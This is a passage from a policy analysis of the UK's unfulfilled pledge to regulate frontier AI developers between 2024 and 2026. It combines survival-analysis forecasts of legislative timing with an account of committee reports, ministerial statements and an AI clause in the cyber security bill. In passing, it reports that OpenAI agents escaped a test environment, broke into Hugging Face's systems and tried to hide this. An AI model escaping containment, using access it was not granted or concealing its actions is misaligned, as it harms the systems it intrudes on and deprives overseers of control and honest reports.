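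When observation stops at a fixed date, estimates based only on finished bills are biased toward quick cases. A bill introduced two months before that date counts as finished only if it took less than two months. Pending bills are censored, meaning their final durations are unknown, but each will take at least as long as it has already waited. An estimate should use that information.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

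Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard method in 1958, and medical researchers use it to estimate how long patients survive when some are still alive at the end of a study. Here "survival" means that a promise still has no Act. S(t) is the estimated probability that a promise is still without one t months after a party or minister made it:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₖ/nₖ)

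The formula has one factor for each month up to t in which at least one promise was enacted. In each factor, d is the number of promises enacted that month, and n is the number not yet enacted and still under observation just before that month. A censored promise counts towards n until observation of it ends, and its removal does not lower S.

The 20 technology promises are few enough to work through by hand. The time to enactment runs from the month of the general election for manifesto promises, and from the month of the first firm commitment for the others, until Royal Assent for an Act that carries out the promise. Age checks therefore count as enacted, although they never started. Broadband switching and gambling count as having no Act because the rules came by other means.

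Three promises are censored because they had not become law when their records ended, before month 60. The cyber security bill was still in Parliament in October 2026 (month 27), and the promise on online advertising had no bill by then (month 39). The record for police biometrics ends at the 2024 election (month 55).

| Month | Promises without an Act (n) | Enacted (d) | Factor | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
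| 11 | 20 | 4 | 16/20 | 0.800 |
| 18 | 16 | 1 | 15/16 | 0.750 |
| 23 | 15 | 1 | 14/15 | 0.700 |
| 24 | 14 | 1 | 13/14 | 0.650 |
| 28 | 12 | 1 | 11/12 | 0.596 |
| 35 | 11 | 1 | 10/11 | 0.542 |
| 37 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.488 |
| 42 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.427 |
| 76 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.355 |

Between months 24 and 28, n falls from 14 to 12 because Parliament enacted one promise and the cyber security bill dropped out of observation. S stays the same in months without an Act.

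S, the estimated share of promises not yet enacted, first drops below one half at month 37, so the estimated median wait is 37 months. The median for the 12 enacted promises alone is between 23 and 24 months, more than a year shorter. The same method applied to the 27 bills on Parallel Parliament's list gives a median passage of 221 days instead of 176.

The method assumes that censored cases have the same prospects of enactment as the cases still under observation. That is doubtful here. The cyber security bill was well advanced in Parliament and had a better chance than most, while the promise on online advertising has probably lapsed, so the errors partly offset each other.

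### When time has passed without a law

Labour's AI pledge has already used up part of its time. Counting from the July 2024 election, December 2026 is month 29, and month 60 is July 2029, just before the last possible date for the next election. A forecaster needs the chance of an Act in the remaining months, given that none has come so far:

P = (S(29) − S(60)) / S(29)

Out of 1,000 promises like the 20 in the table, about 596 would still have no Act at month 29, and 427 would have none at month 60. A promise with no Act at month 29 therefore has a 28% chance of getting one by month 60 (169 out of 596). Dividing by S(29) excludes the promises that Parliament had already enacted. On election day, the same table would have given a 57% chance of an Act within 60 months, so 29 months without one halve the estimate.

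The 28% is based on only three Acts among the 11 promises still waiting at month 29. Treated as a simple proportion, that has a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 57%. All three Acts came from the four commitments that ministers made in office, while none of the seven manifesto promises became law between months 29 and 60. The list of ministerial commitments probably leaves out some forgotten failures, so the real gap between the two groups may be smaller.

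Whether a bill exists probably explains more about whether a promise becomes law than where the promise came from. All three promises that became law in this period had a bill before Parliament by month 29, though ministers introduced the digital markets bill only in that month. The other eight had no bill by then, and none was seen to become law by month 60, although two were not observed for the full 60 months. Eight failures in a row are still compatible with an underlying chance of up to about 30%. But the estimate for a promise without a bill at month 29, such as the AI pledge, should be below 28% unless other evidence favours it.

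### What a parliament's age changes

In every parliament from 1997 to 2015, the first session produced the most government Acts, according to the Institute for Government's *26 Bills Later*. The coalition's four sessions produced 42, 28, 25 and 26. Because the first lasted about two years and the last less than ten months, the monthly rate rose from about 1.8 Acts to about 2.7.

The parliament elected in 2019 passed government Acts at a steady rate. Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Leader of the House* gives an official count of 44 for the 2019–21 session and 34 for 2021–22, and Kennedys' *Dissolution of UK Parliament* counts 18 for the final session, which the election cut short. Each of these sessions averaged between 2.7 and 2.9 a month. Routine finance and supply Acts raise the average slightly in the short sessions, but there is no sign that Parliament passes fewer laws as an election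 approaches.

The chance that a particular promise becomes law can still fall over time. The business committee favours bills that are politically important and well prepared, so the promises still waiting after a few sessions tend to be less urgent or less developed. Bills also become harder to manage late in a parliament, when a government has lost political capital and its MPs are worried about their seats, according to the Institute for Government's *A tale of two bills highlights the government's parliamentary problems*.

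The technology promises weakly fit this pattern. On average, about 1.7% of the promises still waiting became law each month up to month 29, and about 1.2% each month from then to month 60. With eight enactments in the earlier period and three in the later one, the difference could easily be chance.

Royal Assents also cluster at the end of a session. In 2022 the government expected ten of its bills to become law in the last week of the session, after 22 had done so in the preceding months, according to PoliticsHome's *These Are The Five Bills Getting Delayed Until The Next Parliamentary Session* (2022). Nine Acts received Royal Assent on the last day of the 2024–26 session. A forecast for a particular year therefore depends heavily on whether a session is due to end that year.

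The biggest burst of enactment comes before an election, in the few days between its announcement and the dissolution of Parliament, a period MPs call the wash-up. Johnstone (2017) reported in *IfG issues scrutiny warning over ‘wash-up’ legislation* that 13 of the 24 government bills passed that session became law on the last sitting day. The official count for the session is 32 Acts, which would make the share 41% instead of 54%. In 2024, eight bills passed in two sitting days and ministers dropped ten.

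The wash-up favours bills that are nearly finished and that the opposition will accept, and it can't help a pledge that has no bill. Ministers need the other parties' cooperation, so they often cut the disputed parts. In 2017 they removed more than half the clauses of a finance bill. Even a bill with cross-party support can fail, as the bill to phase out smoking did in 2024.

To keep the AI pledge, ministers therefore need to introduce a bill early enough to expect to pass it before the election. A bill introduced in May 2028 would have about 14 months before the summer of 2029. The digital markets bill, which took 13 months, would have fitted in that time, but the Online Safety Bill, which took 19, would not. The government decides when a session ends, so ministers could extend the final one, but not beyond the election. An early election would leave less time.

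The rules would bind companies before the election only if ministers moved much sooner. The digital markets law spent 13 months in Parliament, and its rules took effect eight months later. At that pace, ministers would have to introduce a bill by about November 2027. The same two stages took 36 months for the online safety law, and at that pace even a bill introduced in December 2026 would be too late.

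## The UK promise to regulate frontier AI, 2024 to 2026

Labour made its most specific promise on frontier AI before taking office. In February 2024 Peter Kyle, then its technology spokesman, said that a Labour government would introduce a statutory code requiring AI companies to share information about their testing, according to Bird & Bird. The leading companies had already agreed to share some of this voluntarily, so the code would largely have made an existing practice mandatory.

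Labour's June 2024 manifesto had wider aims and less detail. In one sentence, quoted by Computer Weekly, the party promised the binding rules for frontier developers and a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. It also promised a Regulatory Innovation Office to help regulators keep up with new technology. Ministers have since delivered the office, which needed no Act, and the ban, which only extended an existing offence.

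The promise to regulate developers weakened within weeks of the election. In *The King's Speech 2024*, delivered on 17 July, ministers undertook only to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models. This wording committed the government only to trying, and left it to decide later what kind of law it wanted. According to Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024), the programme contained more than 35 bills but no specific law on AI. UKTN (2024) noted that observers had expected an explicit commitment to a bill.

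### Three missed dates

After Kyle became technology secretary, he repeated the promise, telling a Financial Times conference in November 2024 that the government would legislate the following year. He wanted to make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and to give the AI Safety Institute more independence from ministers. Rishi Sunak's government had set up the institute in 2023 to test new models for dangerous abilities before and after release. It became the AI Security Institute in 2025.

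The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had originally planned to publish a bill before Christmas 2024 but no longer expected to do so before the summer, partly because they wanted to align with Donald Trump's new administration. In June the paper reported a further delay of at least a year. Kyle now planned a "comprehensive" bill for the next parliamentary session, covering both safety and copyright.

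Ministers dropped a short bill, reportedly planned for their first months in office, that would have required developers to give the institute their models for testing. The bill was close to what the manifesto had promised, and the plan for compulsory testing ended with it. The comprehensive bill would have been harder to pass, because peers were already fighting the government over AI companies' use of copyrighted work and the Salisbury Convention would not clearly have protected the parts on copyright.

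In September 2025 Starmer moved Kyle to another department and made Liz Kendall technology secretary. The next King's Speech, on 13 May 2026, contained no AI bill of either kind, so ministers had missed three of their own target dates: Christmas 2024, the summer of 2025 and the new session.

### What ministers said in 2026

The new bill most relevant to AI in the May 2026 speech, which ministers called the regulating for growth bill, was meant to loosen rules. It would let regulators set up "sandboxes", in which companies can test new products under relaxed rules and close supervision. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, recorded in Hansard (2026), the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones said that, according to the government's briefing notes, ministers might permanently disapply the law a sandbox had relaxed if the trial succeeded.

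Baroness Lloyd of Effra, the minister who replied to the debate, said that "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use". Under that approach, for example, the medicines regulator oversees an AI tool that doctors use, but nobody regulates the developer of the underlying model. The government had written to 19 regulators in January 2026 to ask how they would enable safe innovation with AI.

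Lord Harper, a former Conservative minister, asked why the government had changed course. Lloyd replied that AI is a general-purpose technology and that existing regulators understand the risks in their own sectors. That is a reasonable argument against a single law for every use of AI, which was the subject of the debate. But Lloyd did not explain why Labour had dropped the rules it had promised for a handful of developers, and her word "most" did not rule them out. Baroness Alexander, a Labour peer, had asked when a consultation on AI regulation would begin, and Lloyd gave no date in her speech.

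The fullest explanation came from Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, who gave evidence to MPs on 8 July, shortly before Burnham became prime minister. In the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), Charlie Maynard, a Liberal Democrat MP, asked whether it was satisfactory that the institute had no legal power to demand models before release. Narayan replied that being able to test models before release mattered more than legislation. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had such access by law. He said Britain was also the only other country with early access to the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, which it had won through the institute's expertise. He therefore thought a switch to legal powers should be judged by whether it would improve that access. He did not rule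 out making access a legal requirement later.

### A new prime minister and a merged department

Burnham took office in July 2026 and abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its work on AI went to an enlarged Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, whose main job is to promote business. The secretary of state there, Jonathan Reynolds, is at least the third cabinet minister to be responsible for the pledge. Burnham also made Narayan a more senior minister, with a seat at the cabinet table.

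That summer, during an internal test at OpenAI, AI agents escaped their testing environment, broke into the systems of the machine learning company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. The government responded by announcing a team to handle incidents involving AI agents, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). It still did not introduce legislation to fulfil the manifesto pledge.

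By September Burnham had turned to diplomacy, and planned to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a global AI agreement, with Britain as a neutral mediator, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*. The same day, Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, reported that Britain had not signed a declaration led by Finland that called for AI to remain under human control. On 8 October Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, reported that the government was struggling to agree how far its domestic rules should go and which risks they should address.

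Four days later, in a speech at Imperial College London titled *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary", and added that the government would not rely on law alone. This committed ministers to very little, since they would decide when a law was necessary. His examples of decisive action were a ban on using AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent and a planned ban on social media for under-16s. Neither requires developers to make their most powerful models safe.

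Narayan supported his argument with the example of factory inspectors. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in mills, but they achieved little until 1833, when Britain appointed its first four inspectors. He concluded that the state needs expert institutions as well as new laws. But the example also supports his critics, because Parliament created the inspectors in that year's Factory Act and gave them a legal right of entry to mills, which the experts at the AI Security Institute do not have for the companies they study.

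Also in October, ministers proposed adding an AI clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, so they were open to some new powers. But that bill mainly concerns the security of essential services and is not the law on frontier developers that the manifesto promised.

### Two committees ask for a law

Two parliamentary committees called for legislation in the autumn, but they wanted different laws. The first was the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers. On 14 September, its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) described the existing law as "patchy and confused". The committee was mainly concerned about discrimination, privacy and redress, in cases such as the profiling of prisoners and face recognition in public places. It wanted a new body to oversee the whole AI supply chain (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

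The committee's most direct challenge to regulation at the point of use was that large developers can pass legal responsibility to the companies and public bodies that use their systems, even though these users are often less able to spot or fix a fault. The government replied on 20 November by emphasising the role of existing regulators.

The second committee, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, looked at frontier models in particular. It had questioned Narayan in July and was renamed after the departments merged. On 13 October it heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns, then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. The next day its Labour chair, Liam Byrne, said in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) that MPs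 could not let companies "unleash dangers they cannot control".

Five weeks later, on 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its first report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee, seven of whose 11 members are Labour MPs, called for an AI safety bill and a regulator. It found that Britain has no legislative framework for frontier AI and listed ten resulting gaps.

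They praised the AI Security Institute but explained that, when cooperation is voluntary, a company can refuse access to a model before release or keep an incident to itself. If the institute thinks a model is dangerous and the company disagrees, nobody has the power to act on the institute's view.

The MPs thought one Act would not be enough and suggested that Britain might need five approaches together: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, a set of digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. A government following the report would still have to choose which part to legislate on first.

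### International agreement first

The prime minister, Andy Burnham, answered questions about AI on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees. Byrne (2026) published a transcript of his exchange with Burnham in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Burnham read out a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that, if development continues as it is, AI might improve faster than people's ability to supervise it, though the institute said it was highly uncertain about this. He also said that some people in the AI companies had told him intervention was needed.

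He set out four principles for a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree with other G20 countries. The principles overlap with most of the gaps in the committee's report.

| Burnham's principle | Related gaps found by the committee |
|---|---|
| People control AI at every level and can step in | No power to restrict or halt a release; weak controls on training and on companies' internal use |
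| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | No compulsory incident reporting; weak protection for whistleblowers |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage risk | No legal right of access to models; no independent check of safety claims; no duty to prove safety before release |
| AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse |

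The other two gaps are the lack of a definition of acceptable risk and weak liability rules. Byrne told Burnham that the principles echoed many of those in his committee's report, so the two disagreed less about what developers should do than about whether Parliament should require it before other countries act.

When an MP asked whether there would be an AI bill, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, but accepted that governments might need to start on safeguards sooner. He also acknowledged that the cyber security bill does not fully deal with the problem. The government has given no timetable for a dedicated AI law.

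The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announces a new Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, and another £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. If Burnham wanted a bill, the committee could speed it up by settling disputes between departments. The announcement commits the government to passing only the cyber security bill.

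On 6 December Reynolds went further than the prime minister. Burnham had put a British law second in the order of events, but Reynolds gave reasons why it might be a mistake. He told the BBC that independent testing before release should not be legally required, and that no country could pass such a law on its own. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying that it is "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. Both positions make a British law depend on what other governments do, above all the United States and China.

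### The case against acting alone

Reynolds's main concern was access. He said a law would have backfired if it meant Britain "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin (2026), in *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*, also reports that officials fear the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created.

One risk is that companies stop selling their best models in Britain, or sell them late, which would hurt British businesses and public services. The other is that they stop showing unreleased models to the institute. The second is easier to imagine, because early access is voluntary and a company can withdraw it without losing customers. This access is valuable. In the Lords debate, the crossbench peer Lord Tarassenko said that the institute was the only government body outside the United States to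 receive Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing.

But Britain can lose access without passing any law. Byrne said in July that the United States had delayed British access to some advanced models in recent weeks. Companies also benefit from the institute's work, and Lloyd told peers that Anthropic and OpenAI had both strengthened their safeguards because of its findings. Reynolds's fear that legislating could lose Britain its access is plausible, but it is untested if Narayan is right that no country outside the United States has early access by law.

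Earlier British laws offer a partial comparison. WhatsApp and Signal threatened to leave over the Online Safety Act, but both still operate in Britain. Lord Black, a Conservative peer who chairs the News Media Association, cited Google as another example. After the competition regulator imposed binding requirements on its search business, Google stayed and announced more control for publishers over the use of their work. But these companies already had millions of British users, and a developer deciding where to launch a new model first can more easily delay its release in Britain.

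Reynolds's other argument is that a British law would not reach most AI development, because developers in the United States and China build most of the leading models, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Narayan told MPs that Britain could not stop these models or the capable Chinese ones that developers release openly. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, anyone can download and run it, and a British testing law would not recall it.

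According to Constantin, Byrne answers the jurisdiction argument by saying that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Byrne is partly right. A law could make companies show evidence of safety before they sell a model to British customers, report incidents that affect those customers, and pay for any harm the companies cause. It would have much less control over how a company in California trains a model or uses it internally, and almost none over an anonymous download. Google DeepMind is a partial exception because its headquarters are in London. The jurisdiction argument therefore weakens the case for some of the committee's recommendations but does not defeat the case for a law on sales.

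Other opponents worried about growth. Lord Young, a Conservative peer, argued that red tape favours large companies, which can afford compliance departments, over small rivals. That objection is fair against a law covering every AI company, but weaker against Labour's pledge, which covered only the few largest developers. Lord Markham, another Conservative, compared countries that fall behind in AI because of regulation to the Aztecs, who lost to a smaller Spanish army with better technology. He preferred to keep the institute and let existing regulators handle AI in their own fields.

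### The case for a statute

Supporters of a law argue that the voluntary system guarantees little. Maynard told Narayan that the institute had been unable to verify the final configuration of safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. He said it had produced only interim results on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the testing window was so short. Narayan disputed this and said that the institute had carried out a fairly full set of evaluations. Both could be right, since the institute might test a model thoroughly and still run out of time to check the version released to the public. A legal right of access could include a minimum testing period, which the institute can't insist on now.

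Lord Tarassenko was concerned that a future British government could repurpose the institute or close it overnight, because it is a unit inside a department. He had prepared a private member's bill to make it an independent statutory body, but the bill was not drawn in the ballot. His proposal avoids much of Reynolds's objection, because it would bind the government and need not impose any duty on companies. For the same reason, it would fall short of the manifesto pledge.

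Lord Watson, a Labour peer, argued that point-of-use rules miss the greatest danger. Anthropic had judged Mythos too dangerous for public release, and he warned that a company more driven by profit might have released it anyway. He is one of more than 100 parliamentarians who support a campaign by the group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful models. He also told the House that the government had committed to binding regulation in the 2024 King's Speech. The manifesto contains that commitment, but the speech's wording was weaker.

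Clement-Jones cited polling from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, in which 89% of the public supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. In the same research, 48% rejected lighter rules to keep pace with other countries, so support looks much weaker when people are asked about a trade-off. Such polls are also little evidence of whether voters would punish ministers for doing nothing.

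Many of those who want a law want a different one from the one Labour promised. Lord Holmes, the Conservative peer who opened the June debate, wants broad principles that apply in every sector. Harper wants a short Act giving existing regulators a duty to follow such principles, and he opposes a single AI regulator. He also warned against repeating the Online Safety Act and "still talking about the legislation in seven years' time".

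Baroness Harding, a Conservative peer, wanted a slower process, with a commission like the Warnock committee on human embryology, then a green paper and a white paper. Ministers appointed the Warnock committee in 1982, and Parliament passed the resulting Act in 1990. Ministers could use this disagreement as a reason to delay, and acting would disappoint some of their allies.

### Where the pledge stands

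As of December 2026, 29 months after the election, the government has introduced no dedicated frontier AI bill. It has not promised one in the current session, published a draft or set a date. Burnham's answer to the Liaison Committee was weaker than the standard promise to legislate "when parliamentary time allows", which would imply an agreed policy.

His preferred order also fits badly with Parliament's calendar. Bids for the session expected to open in May 2028 would normally be due in July or August 2027, before the G20 summit in November. A department that waited for the compact before settling its policy would have to bid late or wait for a session opening in about May 2029, at most three months before the last possible date for the general election. Ministers could avoid this by preparing a bill during the negotiations and adjusting it after the summit.

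The government might next change its position when it replies to Byrne's committee. Ministers normally have two months to respond to a select committee's report, so the reply is due around 18 January 2027.

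## AI rules made through other bills

Labour's manifesto promised binding regulation of frontier AI developers but did not say it would come in an AI Act, so ministers could keep all or part of the promise through a bill on another subject. The same sentence of the manifesto promised to ban the creation of sexual deepfakes, and ministers have already kept that promise this way. In October 2026 they also tabled an AI clause to a cyber security bill.

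### The deepfake ban

A sexual deepfake is a realistic but fake intimate image of a real person. Sharing one without consent was already a crime when Labour took office. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it a crime to create one of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to do so. The offence took effect in February 2026, 20 months after Labour's manifesto.

The offence applies to the person who makes or requests the image, and does not oblige the company behind the image generator to test its model or refuse such requests. The ban therefore fulfils Labour's promise on deepfakes but does not advance its promise on frontier developers.

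Peers led by Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher, tried to use the same data bill to make AI companies disclose which copyrighted works they had used in training. Ministers resisted, and the final Act instead requires the government to publish a report on copyright and AI.

The Crime and Policing Act, which became law in April 2026, makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply an AI tool designed to generate child sexual abuse images. But a company that releases a general-purpose model can comply without doing anything new.

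### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill updates 2018 regulations that set security rules for operators of essential services in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and for some digital services such as search engines. It extends the rules to data centres, to companies that manage other organisations' computer systems, and to critical suppliers, whose failure could disrupt an essential service.

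Regulated organisations would have to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). They would also have to report significant security breaches that had not yet disrupted a service.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Ministers announce the bill in the King's Speech | July 2024 |
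| Introduction in the Commons | 12 November 2025 |
| Second reading | 6 January 2026 |
| Reintroduction after carry-over | 14 May 2026 |
| Remaining Commons stages | 16 June 2026 |
| Ministers table the AI clause in the Lords | 19 October 2026 |
| Commons considers the Lords amendments | 24 November 2026 |
| Lords due to consider the Commons' response | 7 December 2026 |

Ministers took 16 months to introduce the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill after announcing it. The bill had reached report stage in the Commons when the session ended, according to POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, and ministers carried it over. By 7 December it will have spent 390 days in Parliament, compared with an estimated median of 221 for the bills of the previous session. Work on the bill began well before Labour took office, and its development has taken more than five years, according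 to Martin (2026) in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*. The first two Commons dates come from Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, and the next two from UK Parliament's *Remaining stages of the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2026).

Peers defeated the government twice on the bill in October, voting for regular reviews of whether the law is fit for purpose and for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cyber security. Neither defeat concerned AI, so the AI clause is unlikely to delay the bill. Both Houses have debated the whole text and only their disagreements remain, so the bill will very probably become law within weeks or a few months.

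### How AI entered the bill

When the bill reached the Lords, ministers were still defending a narrow scope. "We regulate only where we must," a minister told peers on 14 July, according to Westminster Brief. It was unclear whether the bill covered chatbots, so Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's definition of a digital service, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026). This was a probing amendment, meant mainly to make a minister explain the text.

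The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed letting ministers shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, in an emergency (*Alex Sobel's amendment*, from ControlAI, gives the text). The Liberal Democrat Lord Clement-Jones had tabled a longer version in the Lords by mid-August.

His clause would have applied when a security failure involving a widely used AI system posed a "catastrophic risk", such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life. Ministers would have had to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days, and the company could have challenged it in the High Court. Data centre operators and AI providers would have had to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown order and rehearse using it. Failing to comply could have led to up to two years in prison. But these duties too would have depended on ministers making regulations, which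 the clause allowed but did not require.

By early September, ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that threatened national security, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*. Three days later, Kelly (2026) reported peers' calls for emergency shutdown powers in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

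On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan, told MPs that the government was considering how to protect essential services against AI cyber attacks and loss of control (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) defines loss of control as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. The measures Narayan gave as examples were reporting near misses, reducing AI risks across organisations and learning from AI incidents. He did not propose a duty to submit models for testing before release. He said ministers would consider proposals with parliamentarians, technical experts and operators, but ministers tabled the clause only a week later.

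### What the AI clause would allow

Ministers present the clause as a way for the government to find out how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Consultation with industry and secondary legislation would follow.

Smith (2026), a critic, argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the powers are much broader. She says ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them test their own models, and impose sanctions on those that refused. If an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could be covered as a critical supplier. Smith thinks this could happen even if the product were built on an open-weight model, which anyone can download.

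These accounts are compatible, because a minister can ask for a broad power and plan a modest first use of it. But the plan would not bind a later minister, who could use the power more widely or leave it unused for years, as happened with the gambling levy.

Even on Smith's reading, the clause does not match the manifesto closely. Labour promised to regulate the few companies with the most powerful models, but the critical supplier route depends on who uses the model. The rules might therefore miss a frontier developer with no customers among Britain's essential services, yet cover a small company whose weak model helped to run a water network. An accident inside a laboratory, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in the summer, could also fall outside the rules if no essential service were involved.

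The clause would be hard to enforce against American and Chinese developers, as any British law would be. But ministers could put pressure on a foreign developer through its British customers. In August they tabled separate amendments that would let them order companies in critical sectors, on national security grounds, to stop buying from a supplier or to disable its products. The customer would have the legal duty to comply, and the developer would lose that customer's business. Ministers adapted these powers from those used against Huawei in 5G networks, and could keep the supplier's name secret (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*).

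Smith objects most strongly to the lack of scrutiny. The clause arrived at the last main stage for amendments, and she expected the debate on Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. MPs had finished their detailed work on the bill in June, so they could consider the clause only as one of the Lords amendments. The promised consultation partly answers this objection, but Parliament can't normally amend the regulations that follow. In August, before the AI clause existed, Clement-Jones had proposed legally requiring an open consultation, usually of at least eight weeks, before ministers made many of the regulations under the bill.

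Smith also argues that regulation already delays British access to new models. She cites a Centre for the Governance of AI finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The UK had no frontier AI law, so a new one would not be responsible for all the delay. The EU has an AI Act, but its rate was only four percentage points higher, which suggests the Act has a modest effect at most. Other European laws may account for some of the difference.

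A month after ministers tabled the clause, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still called for an AI safety bill. In its report, the committee also asked the government to explain how existing, proposed and new laws would work together. Ministers could use the bill containing the clause to address some of the gaps the committee found, particularly on incident reporting and perhaps on access to models, but not others, such as protection for whistleblowers.

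### Four definitions of success

Whether the government has "regulated frontier AI" depends on what counts. A forecast could use any of four definitions, each limited to law made since the 2024 election:

- Any binding duty: the law places at least one new obligation on frontier developers because of the models they build.
- A power to impose duties: an Act lets ministers create such obligations by regulation.
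- A dedicated frontier AI Act: Parliament passes an Act whose main purpose is to place duties on these developers.
- Duties in force: a frontier developer already has to obey the new obligations.

Without the limit on dates, the test for any binding duty would be too easy to meet, because the Online Safety Act already covered some chatbots and became law before Labour made its promise.

| Measure | Any binding duty | Power to impose duties | Dedicated frontier AI Act | Duties in force |
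|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offences on deepfakes and abuse-image tools | No | No | No | No |
| Cyber bill's power to block suppliers | No, binds customers | No | No | No |
| AI clause, once the bill is law | No | Yes | No | No |
| Regulations under the AI clause, once they take effect | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The table assumes that the regulations would apply to frontier developers, as Smith expects. It omits the bill's ordinary security rules because they could bind an AI company only for another service it runs, such as a data centre.

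In early December 2026 the government had not met any of the four definitions, because the cyber bill was not yet law. It should soon meet the one that requires only a power to make regulations. If the bill became law in January 2027 and ministers worked as fast as they did after the telecoms security and connected products Acts, the AI regulations would start between December 2027 and May 2028, well before the last possible election date. They could take longer, because ministers had settled much more of the policy on telecoms and connected products before those Acts passed. Ministers have given no date for the AI regulations.

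The clause could make a dedicated Act less likely, because a minister who already had power to regulate AI developers would find it harder to persuade the business committee that a new Act was necessary. Ministers who prefer an international agreement first could also point to the clause as evidence that they had acted. But Burnham has accepted that the cyber bill does not fully deal with the problem, and MPs might see from a narrow first set of regulations what was still missing.

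### How researchers would score the promise

The Comparative Party Pledges Project allows one action per pledge, so Labour's sentence counts as two pledges. The deepfake pledge is fully fulfilled. The frontier AI pledge is unfulfilled so far, but the parliament has up to two and a half years left, so the pledge is best treated as a censored case, one whose final outcome is not yet known.

The Institute for Government might reach a different result. It gave the Conservatives' two-part promise on ivory a single rating, and if it did the same here, the deepfake ban would count as progress on the whole pledge. A tally of kept promises could then show that Labour had partly kept its AI pledge, although no frontier developer had a new duty.

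Royal Assent for the cyber bill would make Labour's frontier AI pledge harder to score. A researcher could reasonably call the pledge partially fulfilled, since Parliament would have given ministers power to do some of what Labour promised. But Labour promised binding regulation, and the power would bind no company until ministers used it, so counting the pledge as not yet fulfilled would follow the manifesto's words more closely. The age checks for pornography also show the danger of scoring too early, because Parliament approved them but ministers never brought them into force.

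If regulations bound even some frontier developers, the pledge would most naturally be rated "partially fulfilled". To be rated "fully fulfilled", the rules would have to cover the companies with the most powerful models, whether or not an essential service used those models. This would not require a dedicated Act, because the manifesto never promised one. Urban and Feldman reject partial scores, so they would keep the pledge "in progress" until ministers had done exactly what the party said.

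The British rate of 86% includes partly kept pledges, and a few narrow AI rules made under a cyber security Act could be enough for a pledge to count as one. The rate is therefore a poor guide to the chance of a dedicated frontier AI Act, which would be much harder to achieve.

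## How AI bills have fared in other legislatures

No British government has introduced a bill on the developers of AI models, so there is no British record of how such a bill fares. Legislatures elsewhere have been handling bills of this kind since 2021. These bills form a second reference class, which is closer in subject to Labour's pledge than the gambling and broadband cases are, though the political context is less similar.

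The class contains seven places where a government or legislative leaders set out to bind AI developers, or where legislators passed a law that does. It leaves out laws that bind only people who misuse AI, such as bans on sexual deepfakes. It also misses most of the failures. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that American states have introduced hundreds of AI bills in the past few years. Few people remember the ones that died in committee, so any success rate calculated from this list is too high.

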